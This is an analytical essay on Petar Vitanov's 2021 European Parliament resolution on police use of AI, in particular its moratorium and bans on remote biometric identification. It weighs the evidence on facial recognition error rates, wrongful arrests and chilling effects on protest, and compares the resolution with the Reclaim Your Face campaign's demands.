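# Petar Vitanov's case for banning remote biometric identification in public spaces

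## The 2021 resolution and what it asked for

Petar Vitanov is a Bulgarian politician who sat in the European Parliament in the 2019–2024 term as a member of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), its main centre-left group. He worked on files for the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs, sometimes as rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through committee and plenary. In May 2020 he was rapporteur for the Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2020), about a deal with Belarus on the return of people living in a country without authorisation.

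Vitanov's report on the use of artificial intelligence by police and courts became the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), a resolution of 36 paragraphs. Most deal with audits, liability, transparency and training. A handful deal with remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually without their taking part, by comparing their face, gait or voice with a database. Vitanov wanted to end its use for mass surveillance of public places.

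The resolution began as an own-initiative report, in which Parliament states its position without a legislative proposal before it. It was therefore not binding, as Computer Weekly pointed out, but the campaign network European Digital Rights thought it could influence the debate on the AI Act, the EU regulation the Commission had proposed in April 2021.

### How the technology works

A camera films a street or a station entrance. Software finds each face in the picture and turns it into a template, a string of numbers computed so that two pictures of the same person give similar strings. The software compares this template with the template of every face on a police watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alert. An officer then looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. Police can do all this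 in real time or retrospectively, on recorded footage.

If the operator lowers the threshold, the system finds more of the people on the police watchlist but also produces more false matches, alerts that wrongly identify a person as someone on the list. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

Verification is a much easier task than identification. At a passport gate, a machine compares the traveller's face with the one photograph in their document. Ten thousand travellers therefore require ten thousand comparisons, while ten thousand pedestrians walking past a camera linked to a watchlist of 1,000 faces require ten million. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, the street camera would produce about ten false alerts. At the gate, a false match can happen only if an impostor presents somebody else's passport.

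### From draft to resolution

Work on the file began in early 2020. On 20 February the committee heard experts on facial recognition, risk assessment and predictive policing, Thomas Wahl reported in *EP LIBE* for the criminal law journal eucrim. Tudor Ciuhodaru, a Romanian member of Vitanov's group, wrote the first draft. According to Wahl, in *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*, he already called for a moratorium on police facial recognition, a suspension that can end when stated conditions are met.

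Ciuhodaru's wording appears in *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2016(INI)* on Parltrack, a website that collects members' amendments. He wanted police not to use the systems until the technical standards fully complied with fundamental rights, the results were non-discriminatory, and there was "public trust in the necessity and proportionality" of using them.

Vitanov's own amendments, all eighteen dated 20 July 2020, contain neither a moratorium nor a ban. The closest, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Petar VITANOV related to 2020/2016(INI)*, concerns facial recognition in public places and at airport border gates. He wrote that these uses may pose specific risks to fundamental rights, and that the implications "could vary considerably depending on the purpose, context and scope of use". This seems milder than the clear red lines he would soon speak of. All eighteen also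 appear in Parltrack's *24 Amendments of Tudor CIUHODARU related to 2020/2016(INI)*, so the two men evidently tabled them together. The draft they were amending already contained the moratorium, so Vitanov had no need to propose it again, but he also proposed nothing tougher at that stage.

The call for a ban came from Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Pirate Party who negotiated the file for the Greens/EFA group. He wanted the Commission to ban biometric processing for law enforcement "that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces". He tabled this in the legal affairs committee in June 2020 and again in the civil liberties committee in July. He also proposed replacing Ciuhodaru's moratorium with a passage about the company Clearview AI, presumably because he did not want a suspension that could end.

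Other members proposed both stricter and looser versions of the moratorium. Parltrack lists 204 amendments in the civil liberties committee, including one for a permanent prohibition of facial recognition in public space, schools and health care premises, with a moratorium only for police in semi-public places such as airports. Another, in Parltrack's *13 Amendments of Katarina BARLEY related to 2020/2016(INI)*, would have limited the moratorium to specific police operations. Barley, a German Social Democrat, sat in Vitanov's own group. Support for some pause extended well beyond the left. An amendment that Parltrack records for Gilles Lebreton, of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, suggested a temporary ban until strict rules existed.

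By 24 June 2021 the negotiators had reached a compromise, which Patrick Breyer (2021) put on his website. Ciuhodaru's moratorium had covered police facial recognition in general. The compromise limited it to systems that identify people, with an exception for identifying victims of crime, but made the conditions for lifting it harder to meet. It required empirical evidence instead of public trust, and added democratic oversight and legal safeguards against misuse. It also included Breyer's ban, nearly word for word, and two measures absent from Ciuhodaru's moratorium paragraph: a permanent prohibition on recognising features such as gait and voice in public, and a ban on police use of private face databases.

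The civil liberties committee adopted the report that month by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to European Business Review's *Artificial Intelligence in policing* (2021), a reprint of Parliament's press release. In October the plenary first rejected amendments from some members of the centre-right European People's Party, as Agence Europe reported, and then adopted the whole text by 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions. Vitanov was by then the rapporteur and the public face of the text, but the moratorium originated with Ciuhodaru and the mass surveillance ban with Breyer. Vitanov's main contribution was securing a majority for the two together.

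### What Parliament adopted, paragraph by paragraph

In paragraph 25, the European Parliament divided facial recognition into verification (comparing a live face with the photo in an identity document), identification (comparing a photo with a set database) and detection (picking faces out of live footage and matching them to databases). The paragraph prohibits none of these, but Parliament wanted police to use them only for clearly warranted purposes defined in law, with as little data as possible and limits on storage. Verification could continue if its adverse effects "can be mitigated".

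In paragraph 26, Parliament called for a permanent ban, in publicly accessible spaces, on automated analysis or recognition of "other human features, such as gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice", and of other biometric and behavioural signals. The ban has no exceptions or end date and is not limited to the police. But the word "other" comes directly after a paragraph about faces, so the ban covers every feature except the face, which most of the argument was about.

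Summaries of the resolution often missed this distinction. Pingen's summary in eucrim left out "other", which made the prohibition seem to cover faces as well. Parliament's press office did something similar in its October release, reprinted in European Business Review's *Use of artificial intelligence by the police* (2021), which says members want a permanent ban on "the automated recognition of individuals in public spaces". The June release was more precise and listed gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice.

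Faces come under paragraph 27, the moratorium. Police should not deploy facial recognition systems "that have the function of identification" until four conditions hold:

- the technical standards fully comply with fundamental rights;
- the results are non-biased and non-discriminatory;
- the law provides strict safeguards against misuse, and strict democratic control and oversight;
- there is empirical evidence that deployment is necessary and proportionate.

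All four conditions have to hold at once. The only exception is use strictly for identifying victims of crime. The moratorium would therefore cover searches for a suspected terrorist, and also searches for a missing child unless the police treated the child as a crime victim.

The moratorium is not limited to public places, so it also covers a detective at a desk who runs a suspect's photograph through a police database. Parliament named nobody to decide when the conditions are met, so the suspension could last a very long time or a short one, depending on who judges whether standards are "fully" compliant. Paragraph 25 also uses "identification" only for matching a photo against a database and calls live matching "detection", so a literal-minded reader could argue that the moratorium leaves out live cameras. It is hard to believe that the negotiators meant this, since a live system that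 matches faces to a watchlist plainly identifies people.

In paragraph 28, Parliament called for a ban on the use of private facial recognition databases in law enforcement. Clearview AI had built a database of more than three billion pictures, which Parliament said had been "collected illegally from social networks and other parts of the internet". Parliament also wanted member states to make their police disclose whether they used Clearview or anything equivalent. Greater accuracy would not resolve this objection, because it concerns how a company got the pictures.

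In paragraph 31, the resolution's broadest measure, Parliament asked the Commission to ban "any processing of biometric data" for law enforcement, including facial images, that "leads to mass surveillance" in places open to the public. It also asked the Commission to stop funding research likely to lead to such surveillance. Parliament set no conditions for lifting the ban. It wanted the Commission to use new legislation and, if necessary, infringement proceedings, which can take a member state to court for breaching EU law. Parliament seems to have thought that some of this surveillance was already illegal, since infringement proceedings can only enforce existing rules.

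The scope of this ban depends on what "leads to mass surveillance" means, which the resolution does not define. A live camera has to scan every passing face to find the few on its watchlist. If that alone counts as mass surveillance, paragraph 31 permanently forbids police to use live facial recognition in public, and the moratorium matters only for searches of recorded footage and photographs. If mass surveillance means something more, such as citywide cameras that track everybody all the time, a single camera van at a stadium gate with a short watchlist falls under the moratorium and could one day return.

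There is support for both readings. The phrase "any processing" favours the wide one, as does paragraph 6, where Parliament held that mass surveillance by definition fails the tests of necessity and proportionality, which rules out even a well-run version. Paragraph 30 supports the narrow reading. There Parliament kept Vitanov's and Ciuhodaru's sentence of July 2020 almost intact, including the statement that the implications of remote identification in public places "could vary considerably", and classed biometric identification by police as "high risk" and subject to additional requirements. Parliament would hardly need requirements for the technology if it wanted to end every use of it in public, although the same paragraph also covers uses outside public places. The wide reading fits the words of the ban better, but the text does not settle the question.

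### Vitanov's two press statements

After the October vote, Vitanov's explanation of the moratorium appeared in two versions. In Parliament's press release, he said that members wanted it because the technology "has proven to be ineffective and often leads to discriminatory results". In the S&D Group's *S&Ds on artificial intelligence*, he called for it "so far as the technology proves ineffective or leads to discriminatory results". The two statements are otherwise very similar, so the difference may just be an editor's or a translator's slip. Still, it changes the meaning, because the technology's failure is an established fact in Parliament's version but a possibility in the group's, where the moratorium applies only if the failure occurs.

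Neither matches paragraph 27, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the systems. Police may not deploy them until somebody shows that they are fair, necessary and under control. Parliament did not find there that facial recognition is ineffective, nor did it make the suspension depend on proof of failure. The paragraph's position is more defensible than the one in Parliament's press release because it can still hold if the software is shown to have become accurate. It is also stricter than his group's version, under which police could presumably keep using a system until it performed badly.

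Both statements also quote him as saying that Parliament was calling for such a moratorium "for the first time ever". Parliament had adopted another resolution on AI nine months earlier, in January 2021, by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*. *European Parliament Guidelines Call for Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2021), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, treated that resolution as proposing a moratorium, which would make Vitanov's claim wrong.

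The wording of the January paragraph is more favourable to Vitanov. Patrick Breyer's *Pirates* reproduces it in full, and in it Parliament only "invites the Commission to assess the consequences of a moratorium" and, depending on the results, to consider one. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate and a vice-president of the Parliament, complained at the time that this put off any moratorium until after further assessment. Parliament first called for the suspension outright in October, so Vitanov's claim holds if "calling for" is read strictly, but the idea was much less new than he made it sound. The January paragraph already had most of the conditions that reappear in paragraph 27, including standards "fully fundamental rights-compliant" and strict safeguards against misuse. It was also broader in one way, because it covered all public authorities in public spaces, not just the police.

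## Discrimination and wrong matches: his claim and the evidence

When Vitanov opened the plenary debate on his report on 4 October 2021, he said of discrimination by AI systems, "We actually know for sure that this is the case" (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2021). He thought AI could be dangerous outside autocracies too, because flawed technology "is flawed no matter who uses it and for what purposes". He said people had lost their social security benefits because of faulty AI tools, and police had arrested people because of flawed facial recognition. The victims, he said, were "always the poor, the immigrants, the coloured or the Eastern Europeans".

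He cited four sources: data from NGOs, the civil liberties committee's visit to Washington in February 2020, a recent report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and testimony that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave Congress in May 2019. Readers can't check the first two from the speech, because he named no NGO and gave no finding from the visit. The UN report and the testimony are public, but they support his claim less firmly than he implied.

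### The testimony and the UN report

The ACLU's *Statement of Neema Singh Guliani* (Guliani, 2019) argued that face recognition would harm people of colour most, because the software made more errors on darker skin and police would use it more in communities where they already stopped and arrested more people.

Her evidence for the higher error rate came mostly from other people's research, including a study co-authored by an FBI expert that found leading algorithms performed worse on African Americans and women. The ACLU's own evidence was a small test in which its Northern California branch used Amazon's software to compare portraits of members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. The software falsely matched 28 members. Forty percent of the 28 were people of colour, who made up about a fifth of Congress at the time. Amazon objected that the testers had left the threshold at its default setting,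 well below the one it recommended to police. The test suggests unequal errors, but it also counts against the word "always", since about 17 of the 28 were not people of colour and none was poor.

Guliani also cited a finding that Amazon's software mistook darker-skinned women for men 31 percent of the time. This finding concerns guessing a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from identifying the person, though people often confuse the two.

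Vitanov told Parliament that the ACLU had called the technology "unregulated, dangerous, racially biased and often untested". The phrase is not in Guliani's written statement or in her opening remarks, which are printed in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). In those remarks she did call the technology dangerous and complained that the FBI had not fully tested its systems. Vitanov may have been quoting something else by the ACLU, or summarising.

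The UN report *The right to privacy in the digital age* (OHCHR, 2021), published three weeks before the debate, lists wrong identifications and "disproportionate impacts on members of certain groups" among the High Commissioner's concerns about live biometric recognition. It gives no error rates, and its footnote on this point refers to a submission by the campaign group Privacy International. Vitanov presented the report as confirmation that the systems discriminate, but it is closer to an official statement of concern that they do.

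### What NIST measured

Much better evidence was available in 2021, but Vitanov did not mention it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, regularly tests face recognition software that developers send in. In December 2019 NIST published a study based on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It was the first to examine demographic effects in identification, which NIST calls one-to-many search. NIST broke the results down by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

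In verification, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. The gap usually also appeared in one-to-many searches. But NIST could detect no gap in false matches for some highly accurate identification algorithms. So Vitanov was right that much of the software on the market was known to have unequal error rates, but not every product did.

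NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports similar results. NIST searched a database of about 350,000 adults, born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia, for people who were not in it. It set each algorithm's threshold so that two in every thousand such searches for Eastern European women gave a false match. Its examples include a false match rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women and one about 19 times as high for West African women. Another example is an algorithm that kept every group's rate within three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the database holds more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances of a wrong match.

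These results do not fit Vitanov's list of victims well. He included Eastern Europeans, whom NIST uses as its low-error baseline. With one algorithm, two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 falsely matched about once in 16,000 comparisons, while two Nigerian women over 65 did so about once in 72. Women, old people and the very young also tend to get more false matches, but he mentioned none of them. Including Eastern Europeans is mistaken as a claim about wrong matches, though he may have been thinking of how police and welfare offices treat Eastern European migrants, which NIST does not measure.

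Better cameras would not remove the gap in false matches between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that the gap exists even when the photographs are good, for instance because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. Bad lighting mostly causes the opposite error, where the software misses somebody who is on the list.

The make-up of the watchlist also affects who is wrongly matched. Software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and a similar origin, so a group with many faces on the list has more chances of a false match. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that African Americans are overrepresented in the mugshot databases American police search. San Diego's police had also used face recognition up to two and a half times as often on African Americans as on anyone else.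 Even software with identical error rates for everybody would then produce more false matches for Black people, so Guliani's point about policing would hold even if developers fixed the algorithms. That point is probably a stronger argument than the one about error rates that Vitanov took from the ACLU.

### Live cameras

To illustrate how small error rates affect a large crowd, suppose 100,000 people walk past a live camera, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and the system catches 9. A majority group makes up 80,000 of the crowd and has a false match rate of 0.05%, while a minority group makes up the other 20,000 and has a rate of 0.3%.

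| | Starting rates | Both rates cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts, majority | 40 | 4 |
| False alerts, minority | 60 | 6 |
| Correct alerts | 9 | 9 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | about 92% | about 53% |
| Minority's share of false alerts | 60% | 60% |

At the starting rates, the software correctly classifies more than 99.8% of the people who pass, but nearly all its alerts are wrong because almost nobody in the crowd is on the list. A tenfold improvement spares 90 people a false alert, but the minority still receives 60% of the false alerts despite being only a fifth of the crowd.

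Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition trials in London for their 2019 report. Of the 42 alerts they could assess, they could confirm only 8 as correct. Someone who called the technology ineffective in 2021 therefore had some evidence.

For the year to September 2025, the force reported far better figures: more than three million faces scanned and about 2,000 alerts, of which 10 were false. That is roughly one false alert for every 300,000 passers-by, some 300 times fewer than at the example's starting rates. Vitanov's statement after the vote that the technology "has proven to be ineffective" does not fit the false-alert figures, but these figures do not include how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed.

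The split is still unequal, as eight of the ten people falsely matched were Black. Ten cases are not many, but chance alone would seldom produce such a split unless about half of the passers-by were Black. The cause could be the software, the watchlist or both. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the force's software in 2023. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the threshold police were using, but more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds. Lowering the threshold to catch more suspects can therefore bring the discrimination back.

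An individual's risk of a false alert from a well-run live system now looks very small. Vitanov's discrimination argument is still valid for such a system, but it concerns a handful of people a year in London, and it is hard to justify a permanent ban on that basis alone.

### Searches of recorded images, and wrongful arrests

In a retrospective search, by contrast, a detective submits a picture from a crime scene. In the traditional set-up, according to NIST, the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to an innocent person. The search then has a false positive rate of 100% by design, and only a human investigator can clear the people on the list.

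Some forces do apply a threshold, and this can expose large gaps between groups. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software police use to search custody photographs in a national database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database gave a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women). On this evidence, Vitanov's charge of discrimination applies much better to these database searches than to London's live cameras.

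Documented wrongful arrests also support Vitanov's claim. Steven Talley, one of Guliani's examples, spent nearly two months in custody in Colorado after a mistaken match with a bank robber on surveillance video. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented American cases as of March 2026.

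Nine is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of searches that American police have run, but the true figure could be much higher. Defendants often never learn that a face search led to their arrest. In Pinellas County, Florida, the sheriff's office had used face recognition since 2001, but according to Guliani, the public defender reported never receiving any information about it as evidence that might help a client. Without that information, nobody can calculate how often a search ends in a wrongful arrest.

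Vitanov was therefore right that police had arrested innocent people after wrong matches. But he named no European case, and the United States had no federal law on police use of the technology, so his opponents could reply that European safeguards would have prevented such arrests. Talley's and Woodruff's arrests also both started from recorded footage, not from a live camera in the street. They are a good argument for the moratorium, which also covered searches of recorded footage, but a weaker one for his main demand, a ban on mass surveillance of public places.

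### Can software be racist, and compared with what?

Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian who had drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion on the file, was among the members who rejected the premise. He thanked Vitanov for his work but objected to paragraph 9, which concerns the disproportionate errors that identification software makes with ethnic minorities and other groups. According to the European Parliament's record, he asked whether anybody present thought that artificial intelligence was a racist, a misogynist and a hater of LGBTI people. This misses the point, because the paragraph is about error rates, and an algorithm can confuse two Nigerian women more often than two Polish men without having any attitudes.

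Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish member of the EPP, defended the technology by saying that the racist bias in the foreign examples raised in the debate did not seem to lie in the algorithms. But if the bias lies with the police, a tool that helps them search for more people could spread it further, as Guliani argued.

Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak member who spoke for the conservative ECR group, had a better objection. He accepted that algorithms make mistakes, but wanted to compare their decisions honestly with human ones and use whichever were better. He cited New Jersey's reform of pre-trial detention, which he credited to AI and considered fairer and more efficient. Vitanov did not answer him directly, and his speech contains no such comparison. Human witnesses and police officers also misidentify people, so the software's error rate means little until we know what would replace it.

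Jurzyca's test works well for retrospective searches, where the alternative is an officer looking through photographs or a witness at a line-up. It is harder to apply to live cameras, since no officer can compare 100,000 passers-by with a long watchlist. Without the camera, most of those people would face no check, so its false alerts add to the mistakes officers already make. One would have to weigh those alerts against the arrests the camera makes possible, or against other ways of finding the same suspects.

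### Do human checks catch the errors?

Ylva Johansson, the European commissioner for home affairs, assured Parliament that the accuracy of such systems had "significantly increased in the last years" and that experts must confirm each potential match before anyone acts on it.

She was right about accuracy, and the trend has continued. Grother, who works on NIST's tests, has charted large and lasting gains between 2017 and 2026 in the algorithms of one American developer, Rank One Computing. He also warned that users may keep running old algorithms, in which case the people they scan do not benefit from the gains.

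Vitanov had questioned the value of human confirmation a year before the debate. In July 2020 he and Ciuhodaru proposed a paragraph, listed by Parltrack, in which they warned that people had become "overly trusting in the seemingly objective and scientific nature of AI tools". They were also concerned that authorities lacked the confidence and knowledge "to question or override an algorithmic recommendation". If so, an officer who confirms a match may do little to check it.

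There is a fair amount of evidence for this. Garvie told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that American officers sometimes arrested people based on a face search, skipping identification steps that their departments' policies required. New York police had also submitted a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson to find an unknown man suspected of stealing beer. In Woodruff's case, the Federation of American Scientists notes, surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, so comparing her with the footage should have been enough to rule her out.

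The same thing happened outside policing. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in its shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff were there to judge each match, but they still acted on false ones, confronting customers and searching an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found higher false match rates in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

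In London's early trials, trained police officers did better, though not well. Officers dismissed 16 of the 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray assessed as not credible. This check filtered out many errors, but 14 of the 22 people they went on to stop were the wrong person.

Johansson's two reassurances may also conflict. In the trials, officers had good reason to doubt any alert, since most were wrong. By 2025 only about one alert in 200 was false, and an officer who has seen a long run of correct alerts will probably find it harder to doubt the next one.

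## Anonymity in public and the Reclaim Your Face campaign

Vitanov also made an argument that applies even if facial recognition makes no mistakes. According to the European Parliament's record, he said in his opening speech that if the technology could identify everyone in a group, "the protection of group anonymity no longer exists". People might then change their behaviour, for instance "by no longer participating in peaceful strikes or demonstrations". This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful acts because they may be watched or identified.

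Vitanov borrowed the passage from Muller (2020), whose *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights* had made the same argument to a Council of Europe committee fifteen months earlier, in nearly the same words. He added the mention of strikes. For evidence, Muller cited a 2011 privacy impact assessment on using facial recognition to identify people in the field, which did not study how protesters behave. Elsewhere she wrote that people had been shown to act differently under surveillance, but there she cited a German book on constitutional law. The prediction was plausible, but neither Muller nor Vitanov had much evidence for it.

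### How the argument works

Anyone can see the faces at a march of 10,000 people, but hardly anyone can put names to them. Police have always been able to identify some marchers from photographs, but naming the whole crowd would have taken far too long, and this protected the individual marcher. Facial recognition takes far less time. If police have a database that covers most of the population, such as passport photographs, software can turn a day's footage into a list of names. A civil servant or a migrant with an insecure residence permit may stay away from the march rather than risk appearing on that list.

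People decide beforehand whether to march, based on what they think the police might do. They may therefore stay at home even if the police never run a biometric search or every camera is switched off.

If the software correctly names 60% of the 10,000 marchers and misidentifies many of the others, it exposes 6,000 marchers. A version that correctly names 99% and makes hardly any mistakes exposes 9,900, though it helps people who would otherwise face a wrongful stop or arrest. Vitanov's argument from error therefore weakens as the software improves, while his argument from anonymity gets stronger. Inaccurate software can also deter people, since a passer-by may fear ending up on the list by mistake, but greater accuracy does not remove the deterrent.

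The two arguments also support different measures. Concern about errors supports a moratorium, which can end once the software is accurate and fair. An objection to recognition itself supports a permanent ban or a very firm limit on use, because greater accuracy would not resolve it. Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, came close to making this point in the debate. "It is not only a question of getting the technology good enough", she said, and gave the right to demonstrate as an example of what mass surveillance could take away. Vitanov never drew the distinction. In his closing speech he again attacked "unreliable" applications, which suggests that reliable ones would be acceptable.

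Kaplan (2023) argues in *To be a face in the crowd* that with facial recognition, camera footage is no longer anonymous, and whoever holds it can combine recordings into a detailed profile of a person. This is a reply to the objection that city centres are already full of cameras and people still march.

A harder objection is that a live system with a short watchlist identifies only the people on the list. If the police delete everyone else's template immediately, the ordinary marcher stays anonymous. Muller thought that scanning would intrude on people's psychological integrity even then, but this is difficult to test. A better reply is that marchers can't see who is on the watchlist or check that the police delete anything, so the size of the chilling effect depends on how much people trust their police, which varies a lot between countries.

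It also means that a rule against using the technology at protests could restore much of the protection, if people trusted the rule. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency took a similar position in its 2019 paper on live facial recognition. According to a summary by the German campaign group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst (2020), the agency considered use at demonstrations hardly ever necessary or proportionate, but accepted exceptional uses such as fighting terrorism or finding missing people. Vitanov's argument supports a ban at protests more easily than one in every street and station. To justify the wider ban, he would need to add that people cannot tell one use from another, or that police given the technology for one purpose will eventually use it for others.

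The argument applies to retrospective searches as much as to live ones. Anybody can film a march, and police can search the footage a week later, so switching off live cameras would not by itself restore marchers' anonymity.

### Do people actually stay away?

Many official bodies and campaigners have accepted that remote biometric identification might have a chilling effect. Ursula von der Leyen (2021), the Commission's president, agreed in a letter to members of Parliament that mass surveillance technologies risk "having a chilling effect on our democratic principles". But she objected specifically to "unconditional" use of remote biometric identification, so she accepted Vitanov's premise without accepting a full ban. Such statements are not independent evidence that the effect occurs. For example, INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations, warns that people may avoid places with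 facial recognition, but it cites the Fundamental Rights Agency, whose own paper said only that a chilling effect may occur.

In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, published a survey of more than 1,000 Londoners. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. The question was about events in general rather than protests, and respondents were predicting what they would do. Most respondents found police use of the technology acceptable.

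Studies of actual behaviour mostly concern other kinds of surveillance. Jonathon Penney, a Canadian legal scholar, examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. Page views fell by a fifth or more without anyone having to be caught first, which fits Vitanov's mechanism well. But reading an article is private, whereas many people go on a march to be seen. Anonymity probably matters most to a minority of marchers with a lot to lose, and a count of the whole crowd could easily miss the effect on them.

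The closest behavioural study is *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest and found that authorities bought more of it after protests. To test whether it reduced unrest, they used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Good weather increased unrest less in places where the police had bought more of the technology. This suggests that facial recognition does suppress protest, at least in a state that punishes protesters severely. The study doesn't show whether it frightened people into staying at home or helped the police detain organisers beforehand. There seems to be no comparable study of protest turnout in a democracy.

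### Glukhin v. Russia and the Hungarian law

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to freedom of expression and private life. Russia had not clearly denied using facial recognition, and the judges concluded that police had used it both to identify him from the pictures and to locate him in the metro.

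The software had identified the right man, so the judgment did not depend on a misidentification. The judges also wrote that using such intrusive technology against peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on free expression and assembly, which is very close to what Vitanov had told Parliament two years earlier. But they did not ask whether the arrest had deterred anybody, and European courts don't normally require proof of this. Glukhin had protested alone, so there was no crowd to protect him. The judges objected to the use of facial recognition over a minor, peaceful offence and to the lack of safeguards in Russian law, but they did not condemn all police use of the technology.

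Glukhin's arrest was not unusual. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and reported that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. AlgorithmWatch's *Reclaim Your Face* mentions a case in the EU, the surveillance of protesters at the G20 summit in Hamburg, where police ran facial recognition on recordings to look for rioters.

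Hungary went further in March 2025, when its parliament banned assemblies that break the country's law against showing homosexuality to minors, which in practice meant Pride marches. It also allowed police to identify participants by facial recognition and fine them up to 200,000 forints, about €500. This is almost exactly the situation Vitanov described, in an EU member state and with a crowd that wants to assemble peacefully.

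Police banned that year's Budapest Pride, but organisers estimated that between 100,000 and 200,000 people attended on 28 June. The previous record was about 35,000. The police later announced that they would not fine attendees.

The threat of identification does not always keep people at home, and may even provoke them to attend. But Budapest was an unusual case. The ban had turned a yearly parade into a protest against the government, the city's mayor had adopted it as a municipal event, and issuing 100,000 fines is a lot of work even if software identifies the marchers. Nobody knows how many people stayed away for fear of a fine, and a smaller march without the mayor's backing might have gone very differently.

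Hungary provides better evidence for a different worry, that a later government could easily remove a safeguard. Its police already had the face database and software for investigating other offences, and parliament only had to amend the law to let them use these on marchers. Anyone deciding whether to trust a safeguard must therefore consider this risk too. The Hungarian police submit pictures for a search instead of scanning a live feed, so a ban limited to real-time cameras might not stop them.

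### Reclaim Your Face

Twelve civil society organisations, led by European Digital Rights (EDRi), launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign in November 2020. Protest was a central concern from the start. In the launch statement (reproduced in Reclaim Your Face, 2021), Filip Milošević of Serbia's SHARE Foundation said that biometric mass surveillance threatened people's "ability to organise". His group was fighting the installation of thousands of cameras in Belgrade. The campaign was less cautious than Vitanov about the chilling effect. Vitanov said that people could change their behaviour, while Reclaim Your Face's *Secretive. Unlawful. Inhumane* says that when monitored, "we change behaviour and self-censor".

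The campaign's main instrument was a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official petition, which the European Commission (2021) registered on 7 January. If organisers collect a million signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least seven countries, the Commission must meet them and reply formally, but it does not have to propose a law. Collection began on 17 February 2021 and ended on 1 August 2022, after an extension because of the pandemic.

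The organisers asked for a law that would permanently end "indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometric data", meaning any use that could "lead to mass surveillance or any undue interference with fundamental rights". The full text, given in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, applies to public and private bodies and rules out even trials. As evidence of public support, the organisers cited a Fundamental Rights Agency survey in which 83% of Europeans were against sharing their face data with authorities. This finding concerns attitudes to sharing data and is weak evidence of whether people would avoid a demonstration.

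The initiative collected "almost 80 thousand" signatures, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). This is about 8% of the million it needed, and nearly 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany. The campaign had reported almost 50,000 by mid-April 2021, so well over half arrived in the first two months. It blamed the shortfall on its refusal to buy targeted advertising on social media. It said that only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had succeeded, and that all six had used such advertising. Because so few initiatives succeed, the failure is weak evidence that Europeans didn't care. But it also doesn't support the claim, in an April 2021 letter from 40 members of Parliament, that a ban is "what a majority of citizens want".

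### The campaign's demand and the resolution

Reclaim Your Face set out its demands for the AI Act in *Members of the European Parliament* (2022), an open letter from 53 organisations. The letter and the text of the initiative allow a fairly exact comparison between the campaign's demands and the 2021 resolution.

| | Reclaim Your Face | 2021 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Public authorities and companies | Police for faces, all users for gait, voice and other features |
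| Duration | Permanent | Moratorium on police facial identification, permanent ban on police processing that leads to mass surveillance |
| Timing | Real-time and retrospective | Both under the moratorium, no distinction in the ban |
| Exceptions | None | Identifying victims of crime, under the moratorium |
| Places | Publicly accessible spaces, including online | Publicly accessible spaces for the bans, anywhere for the moratorium |
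| Research funding | Stop funding mass surveillance technology | Stop funding research likely to lead to mass surveillance |

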